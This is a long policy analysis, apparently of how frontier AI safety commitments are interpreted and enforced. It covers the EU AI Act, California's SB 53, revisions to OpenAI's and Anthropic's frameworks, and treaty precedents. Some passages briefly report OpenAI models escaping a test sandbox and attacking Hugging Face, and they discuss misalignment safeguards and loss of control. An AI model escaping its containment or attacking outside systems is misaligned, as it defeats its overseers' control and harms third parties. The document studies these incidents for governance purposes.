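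The companies' best legal argument is that the Act doesn't apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Lawmakers had a reason for the exemption, since a developer that had to satisfy a regulator before every experiment might run fewer safety tests.

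The Commission can also argue from the text, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. Including "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

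The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market. One of the models in the OpenAI incident was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If Sol was already available in the EU when the test took place, the exemption would be much harder to claim for it than for the unreleased model also involved.

A court might reject a third argument, that the attack on a real company was "testing in real world conditions", which the Act excludes from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI meant to keep its models in a closed environment, so the court might hold that the escape was an accident during exempt testing.

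The Commission seems to have a reasonable case where a developer already had the model on the market, and a more doubtful one where it didn't. The companies could also argue that the incidents happened before the Commission had its powers, though the duties were already in force. If the Commission fines either company, the EU courts may take years to settle the point. The Commission could publish its own reading of the exemption much sooner, so that other developers know what it expects of their tests.

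### How California makes a company's promises binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law specifies what the framework must cover, including thresholds and risks from internal use, but mostly lets each company decide what to commit to. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability.

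The company can change its framework, but must publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, including a summary of its risk assessments under the framework. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance, but excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that misread an ambiguous clause might therefore avoid violating this ban but still have broken the separate duty to comply.

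Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. No agency routinely checks compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The first dispute began that way.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning it might remove the obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its own rules required at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was confident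 it complied.

The rule is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Each row lists a capability threshold, the risk it creates, and the safeguards for that risk. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" but doesn't mention autonomy.

The risk column describes the danger that a model could bypass OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The two sides disagree about whether this condition also limits the safeguard in the next column.

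OpenAI thinks it does. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on release day, the company called its wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both capabilities. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy.

The framework gives this reading some support. The safeguards, listed under the heading "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", are supposed to address the risk beside them. A separate passage tells staff to start by identifying how a risk could arise in the deployment they are considering. If a model needs autonomy to escape OpenAI's controls, safeguards against escape would achieve little for a model that lacks autonomy.

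But the rest of the framework supports the Midas Project's interpretation. The safeguard against misuse, in the same column, applies only to "external deployment", so the drafters knew how to include a condition in that column. Another table already suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that has long-range autonomy and reaches High in any category. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would add fairly little.

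A third passage is the most damaging to OpenAI. The framework lists claims the company can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI could therefore cite a model's lack of autonomy to meet the safeguard requirement, but its February reading treats that lack as a reason the requirement doesn't apply at all.

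The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to, because even under the stricter one OpenAI could have complied by showing that the model lacked autonomy. It would have needed to present the evidence in a safeguards report for its internal Safety Advisory Group to assess. The system card suggests this would have been difficult. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions afterwards, would also have been inadequate for such a report, as it acknowledged.

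The evidence on autonomy was mixed. Irregular, an outside tester, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours, and OpenAI referred to "improved long-horizon autonomy" when discussing its own hacking tests.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about two capabilities differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. The two capabilities overlap, since one way to reach High in cybersecurity is to automate a cyberattack from start to finish. A company that can't rule out High cybersecurity capability should therefore be less confident that its model lacks autonomy.

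Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. An outside commentary from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had called cybersecurity the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. That fits the Midas Project's reading, but it was a passing remark. OpenAI stated its own reading before the accusation became public, but only when it already needed that reading to justify what it had done.

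The text better supports the stricter reading, and ambiguities in a framework should count against a company that drafts it alone. That doesn't quite prove the release broke the law. The disputed safeguard applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so any breach happened when its staff began using the model widely, which may have been before the release. The framework doesn't define "large-scale". The attorney general would also have to persuade a court that this was the framework the law had made binding.

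### What followed

In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or lawsuit appears to be public. Ten months later, OpenAI and its critics can both still claim to be right.

In May OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under SB 53. It sorts models into three risk tiers. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year, partly because it had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in those models' system cards. OpenAI again said that it complied, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements.

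The text supports each side on different points. OpenAI promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it some discretion. The document sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, so the company can hardly have broken a promise to assign one. For cybersecurity, the top tier repeats the older framework's definition of "Critical" almost word for word, and OpenAI published that Astra was Critical, so a reader can work out the tier.

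OpenAI's position on loss of control is much weaker. The document says the company currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and SB 53 requires a public summary of assessments under the framework. OpenAI should therefore have summarised the result, unless it never made the assessment, in which case it seems not to have followed its framework. The older framework doesn't help because it has no category for loss of control.

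California's AI law had a different kind of gap when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to tell the state, because most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm and the law excludes safety tests like this one. The exclusion is a little narrower, covering a model that deceives its developer during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A critic could argue that escaping OpenAI's network was different behaviour, but would also have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

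In this case, California is more likely to change the text than to litigate it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An amendment would help with future incidents, but only a court or a settlement can clarify what OpenAI's existing promises required.

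More bodies may soon interpret the same promises. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. If a company uses one framework in all three states, their enforcers could interpret the same sentence differently.

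### Do legal duties make frameworks vaguer?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company that keeps nine of its ten specific promises has broken the law, but a violation is hard to prove if the company promised only to take "appropriate" measures. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, similarly described companies as free to choose the rules they then have to follow.

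OpenAI's two documents offer the most direct evidence.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025, voluntary when written) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026, written to meet legal duties) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | Also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation |
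| A model that could automate cyberattacks | Names the safeguards, including those against misalignment | "Appropriate safety mitigations" |
| A model at the highest cyber level | Halts development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Withholds the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testers | Will use them if it decides that deeper testing is needed and they are available | "May" ask for outside input |

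The legal document covers more risks and much smaller disasters, but it is vaguer about what OpenAI will do. It doesn't tie specific safeguards to any tier, so the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex could hardly arise under it. OpenAI says it will keep using the older framework where its practices go beyond legal requirements. In effect, it has put its more specific promises in the document it doesn't present as its SB 53 framework.

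This supports the objection, but it comes from one company, and the timing has other explanations. The newer document also serves as the public summary of a framework under the EU code, and the version the AI Office receives may be more specific. OpenAI has not withdrawn its older promises. A false statement about whether it is keeping them could still be illegal in California if it misled people about catastrophic risk.

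Voluntary frameworks were also vague. The evaluation that criticised their wording came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute later found that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and Meta's became more detailed. The law may therefore push companies with weak frameworks to write more while encouraging those with the most specific frameworks to write less. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the wording of every company's framework before and after the law, though it would be quite easy.

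Lawmakers can limit the problem by requiring a minimum level of detail. The EU code does this by listing what a framework must contain, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer could write to satisfy the code and SB 53. California has not yet settled how detailed frameworks should be, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists this among the choices the state faces as it implements SB 53. Lower penalties for companies that promptly report their own breaches would also make specific promises less risky.

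### Decisions without published reasons

The US federal government has acted faster than either the EU or California, but has explained much less. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

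A Lawfare analysis from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

Officials who can delay a release are deciding what counts as safe enough, even if they don't call it interpretation. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably learned something about the government's standard from these episodes. Other developers can't tell whether the government objected to the models' capabilities, their safeguards or who would have access. Outsiders also can't check whether officials treated the two companies alike.

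Some of this is reasonably kept secret, since an attacker might learn from a published test result which model to use and for what. But the government could publish its criteria and a short account of each decision without the technical findings. The US tax authority does something similar when it tells a taxpayer how the law applies to a planned transaction. It later publishes the ruling without identifying details, so other taxpayers can see how officials reason, though they can't rely on the ruling as precedent.

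### Complaints to the OECD's National Contact Points

The OECD's system is almost the reverse, with open access and no power to compel. Its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which date from 1976, are non-binding recommendations to companies on matters such as human rights, the environment and consumer protection. Each of the roughly 50 governments that adhere to them must maintain a National Contact Point to hear complaints, including those from trade unions, campaign groups and affected individuals.

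The contact point first decides whether a complaint deserves further examination. If so, it offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end. Some contact points also say whether the company followed the guidelines. Contact points aim to finish in about a year but often take longer. A company can refuse to take part.

Their record is modest. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, reviewed 250 complaints from communities and non-profits between 2000 and 2015. It found that about 14% had produced some beneficial result and only 1% had directly improved conditions for the people affected. OECD Watch supports complainants, so it may set a high standard for success, but the figures are low even allowing for that.

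The closest cases to AI safety concern surveillance. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point that Gamma International had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. Two years later the contact point published its conclusion that Gamma's approach to human rights fell short of the guidelines. It couldn't establish whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain, because the company didn't provide the information it needed. The Swiss contact point took up a complaint about links between the bank UBS and Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. No completed case about a frontier developer's safety pledge appears to be public.

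A complaint to a national contact point under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises could be worth trying. The OECD updated the guidelines in 2023 to cover the development and use of technology more clearly. Under them, companies should assess the harm they might cause and avoid misleading consumers. A complainant couldn't ask a contact point to enforce the Seoul commitments, but could use a broken commitment as evidence that a developer had neglected its own standards. American developers would normally answer to the US contact point, which is part of the State Department, and a government that is negotiating with the same companies may not want to criticise them.

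The hosts of the next AI summit could appoint a panel of three people whom no developer pays. Like the contact points, the panel would be open to anyone, who could ask it what a commitment means. The hosts could reduce some of the delay by asking it to publish an opinion within 60 days. A company could ignore the opinion, as companies ignore contact points. But in 2025, critics of Google had no neutral opinion to cite on whether an "experimental" release counted as deployment, and such a panel could have answered that question using only public documents.

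## Responding when a signatory changes its own reading

A neutral opinion on what a commitment means is of limited use if the company can rewrite the commitment soon afterward. Companies control their own safety frameworks, and the Seoul text expressly allows their approaches to evolve. A government can't rewrite a treaty alone, but it can claim that the treaty never meant what the other parties thought. Signatories tend to call such changes clarifications, and the others have to decide whether to accept that description.

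### Telling clarification from revision

Comparing the old and new wording, or the old and new explanations if the wording is the same, shows whether a signatory has revised its commitment. It has if the new version allows conduct that the old one forbade, whatever the signatory calls the change. The timing can suggest why it made the change. A company that loosens a limit years before any model approaches it may have learned something, but one that does so when a model is about to exceed the limit, or already has, is more likely to be trying to escape the commitment.

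Suppose a company has promised "timely" reports of serious incidents and told its customers in January that this means within three days. In June it announces that "timely" means within 30 days. A report on day 20 would have broken the promise as the company explained it in January, so the June announcement is a revision, even though the wording of the promise hasn't changed. If the company had never explained the word, the announcement would be a clarification, though a lenient one. Either way, the June definition should not apply to an incident that happened in May.

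Treaty lawyers presume that parties who agree on a new reading are interpreting their treaty, not amending it. A signatory that loosens its own duty without anyone's agreement has less claim to that presumption. Revising a commitment isn't necessarily wrong, since some rules turn out to be bad, but a company that does so owes people more explanation than one that only clarifies the wording.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

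The best-documented dispute of this kind concerned the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles. Article V committed them not to "develop, test, or deploy" such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers and other weapons in space.

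On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the ABM treaty allowed the two countries to develop and test defences based on new technologies. The argument came from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. The treaty defined an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, so on Sofaer's broad reading Article V covered only those 1972 technologies. He also cited a statement attached to the treaty, in which the two countries agreed to discuss limits on future systems "based on other physical principles". He argued that this statement would have had little purpose if Article V already banned such systems in space.

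On the narrow reading, the word "currently" showed that the list was only an illustration, so Article V covered every technology. The attached statement still had a purpose, because it dealt with new technologies for fixed, land-based systems, which the treaty allowed each side to develop and test.

The broad reading allowed a test of a laser in orbit, which the narrow reading forbade. The Reagan administration's own reports to Congress had used the narrow reading as recently as early 1985, so the broad reading was a revision, and it came when the government had a programme that would benefit from it. Within days, after protests from Congress and allied governments, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the administration considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep the programme within the narrow one for the time being.

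The Senate objected partly because it had approved the treaty in 1972 based on what officials told it then. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the evidence and gave three speeches on it in March 1987. He found that officials had told senators in 1972 that the ban covered future technologies in space, and that both governments had since behaved accordingly. The secret negotiating record was less clear. Sofaer thought it showed that the Soviet negotiators had never accepted a ban on future technologies. Nunn found some ambiguity in it, but not enough to outweigh what officials had told the Senate. The American negotiators also disagreed with each other. Gerard Smith, who had led the delegation, defended the narrow reading, while Paul Nitze, one of its members, came to support the broad one.

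The 1972 testimony was the better evidence for the Senate's purposes, because it was public and senators had relied on it. A government that could later disown its testimony by producing secret papers could get the Senate's consent to one treaty and then carry out a different one. Sofaer had a fair point, though, that what American officials told the Senate couldn't bind the Soviet Union.

Congress settled the practical question in late 1987 by restricting funds for tests that would go beyond the narrow reading. When the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, it added a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and Senate both understood it at the time. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had meanwhile agreed to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972", which let each keep his own reading. The Clinton administration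 formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the ABM Treaty, which ended in June 2002. Many people disliked that decision, but it was clearly a withdrawal and not a new interpretation.

### Handling lesser ambiguities in private

The Standing Consultative Commission was the treaty's body for handling ordinary doubts. Delegations from the two governments met in Geneva, usually twice a year, and neither government could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

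One of the commission's successes concerned a ban on testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty left undefined. American intelligence had noticed that a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking missiles during test flights. The United States raised this in the commission in 1975, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. In 1978 the two sides agreed on what the phrase meant. Because the talks were private, the Soviet Union could stop without admitting it had done anything wrong.

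Private talks work best when neither side badly needs a particular answer. The commission failed to resolve a dispute over a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. The Soviet side insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and its foreign minister admitted the violation only in 1989.

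AI companies could use a similar arrangement for questions such as what counts as a "major" update to a model. They should publish any definition they agree on, because they made the promise partly to the public. They could keep confidential who raised the question and why.

### OpenAI's provision on competitors

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), allowed the company to deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, with no exception for what competitors did. The April 2025 version added an exception. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

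To use the provision, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI reasons that a competitor's reckless release raises the risk for everybody and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. If a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, blocking it in one more model may inconvenience honest users and barely slow an attacker.

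OpenAI's change log describes the addition as an effort to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", meaning the risk that one company's model adds to what exists already. But the addition was a revision, because it allows OpenAI, in some circumstances, to release a model with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise require. Such a release was previously ruled out regardless of what competitors did. In OpenAI's favour, it made the change when, by its own account, even its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks.

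Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, in connection with it. To illustrate the worry with invented numbers, if OpenAI requires safeguards worth 80 points and a competitor releases a comparable model with 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective. The least careful developer would then set the minimum for every developer with a similar rule. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent some of this decline, but if five companies each lowered their safeguards, each could truthfully claim that its own change added little risk.

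The Seoul text has no such exception. It requires a company to stop if it can't keep risks below its own threshold, even if a competitor has already made an unsafe release. OpenAI can reply that a company may define its threshold as the risk its model adds to what already exists. But that threshold would loosen with every unsafe release, as Amazon's threshold for biological weapons arguably does.

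The two versions also differ in a way that the log doesn't list. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, at intervals its safety group would set or at the request of its leadership or board. The 2025 version leaves outside evaluation largely to OpenAI's discretion. The log covers only "key changes", so the omission may be innocent, but a reader who relied on the log would have missed that the promise of outside scrutiny had weakened.

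### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was firmer about pausing training. PC Gamer quotes its statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced it on 24 February 2026. It turns the more demanding safeguards into industry-wide recommendations, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

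The old pledge also had an exception, in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy had limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", and that Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

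The effect of the 2026 change depends on what competitors are doing. The table covers a hypothetical case in which Anthropic has a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and can't yet make it adequately safe.

| Competitors | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly far behind | Pause | Delay while it has a significant lead |
| All have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
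| One is going ahead recklessly | Pause, or lower its requirements under the footnote | May go ahead |
| Nobody knows | Pause | May go ahead |

The clearest revision, shown in the bottom row, is that uncertainty no longer counts in favour of stopping. Both duties to delay in version 3.0 depend on clear or strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic didn't call its main change a clarification, and it gave several reasons for making it (Anthropic, 2026). The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so the company often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards to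 be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor).

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can point to the footnote, but a reader could fairly assume that the policy's opening description mattered more. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people think the pledge was more binding than it was. They add that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract less attention. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance preferred an honest retreat to a promise it wouldn't keep.

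That is a good argument for changing the policy, but people had already relied on the pledge. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because of it gains little from learning in 2026 that it was unrealistic.

Anthropic acted before reaching the higher levels at which the pledge would have been hardest to keep, but it had already come close to a lower one. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company wrote on 10 February that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Version 2.2 required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it couldn't rule this out. Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later. The immediate consequences were modest, since crossing it mainly required security that Anthropic already had and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment.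 Anthropic had published a report on much the same subject on 10 February.

In November the Center for AI Safety organised a protest on the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. "Weakened" is accurate, but "quietly" doesn't fit version 3.0, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation. It better fits a revision in May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude more kinds of insider from those its security standard had to stop, eight days before it first put that standard into effect. Anthropic still listed that change in the public log and gave reasons for it.

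Anthropic met the Seoul condition that companies explain changes to their approach, but the clause on halting is harder to satisfy. Version 3.0 of its policy covers cases where risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic proceeds partly because its own share is small. Like OpenAI, Anthropic would have to argue that its Seoul threshold measures only added risk. Version 2.2 included a statement that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments, which version 3.0 omits. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating which of its current thresholds are the ones it promised at Seoul.

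Later versions moved back a little. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases as well. This is better than not addressing those cases, but the company could consider a pause and reject it without breaking the commitment.

### What the other signatories can do

The least demanding request is for notice and reasons before a change takes effect. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to publish changes before they took effect. Version 3.0 requires publication "prior to or on" the effective date, and the company announced that version on the day it took effect. OpenAI's framework describes who inside the company approves a change but doesn't require the company to warn outsiders. California's law doesn't require advance notice either, because it gives companies 30 days after a significant change to publish it.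 The 30-day reply period in the redrafted Seoul clause could apply to any loosening of a framework, so that governments and customers could respond while the company could still reconsider.

A published comparison of versions makes it harder to present a revision as a clarification. Anthropic offers marked-up copies for several minor updates but lists none for version 3.0, where readers most needed help. A marked-up copy may be useless for a complete rewrite, since nearly every line would change. A table of cases like the one above, in which the company states what each version requires in each case, would work better.

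Such a comparison would also have helped with version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026. Anthropic had defined one threshold as AI that could "compress two years" of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and the company chose progress. That is the more lenient reading, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic said on its web page that the update did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's log.

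That episode also supports giving people time to object before a change takes effect. Readers found the ambiguity only after version 3.0 was in force, and Anthropic needed five weeks to fix it. If it had published a draft, it could have fixed the wording first. Silence during the objection period shouldn't count as agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that doesn't object to another's reservation within 12 months usually counts as having accepted it, but states have foreign ministries to track reservations, while most of the people a safety pledge protects have no equivalent.

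A government that objects should put its protest on record. Siam lost a temple partly because it did not object to a map, whereas the Soviet Union rejected the broad reading of the ABM Treaty at once, so nobody could later claim that it had agreed. A useful protest identifies the clause, the earlier reading and the evidence for it, and states what the objector still expects. *The MisAnthropic Statement* does little of this. It names no clause, and its signatories presumably want different things from Anthropic, since they range from Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, to Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster technological progress. The statement shows that many people object, but not which promise they want restored. The governments that hosted the Seoul summit could write a more specific protest, which Anthropic would find harder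 to ignore.

The most drastic response is for other signatories to treat themselves as released from the commitment. Under treaty law, for example, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. This gives each party a reason to keep its promises, since breaking them could free the other side from its own. It also seems unfair to hold a careful company to a rule its competitors ignore. OpenAI's provision and Anthropic's old footnote both rest on this idea.

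But treaty law makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. A state can't mistreat prisoners because its enemy does, since the prisoners would suffer for somebody else's breach. Safety pledges are closer to that case than to an arms treaty. If one developer drops its protections against biological weapons and a second follows, the people at risk are mostly outsiders who have broken no promise. It is easier to defend releasing companies from duties they owe mainly to each other, such as sharing information about security flaws.

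If a company insists on a right to relax a safeguard in response to a competitor's conduct, it should at least have an outsider confirm what the competitor did, limit the change to that safeguard, and restore it once the competitor improves. Reciprocity can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost. If a competitor made the same promise, both companies would have a reason to show each other the safeguards they have built.
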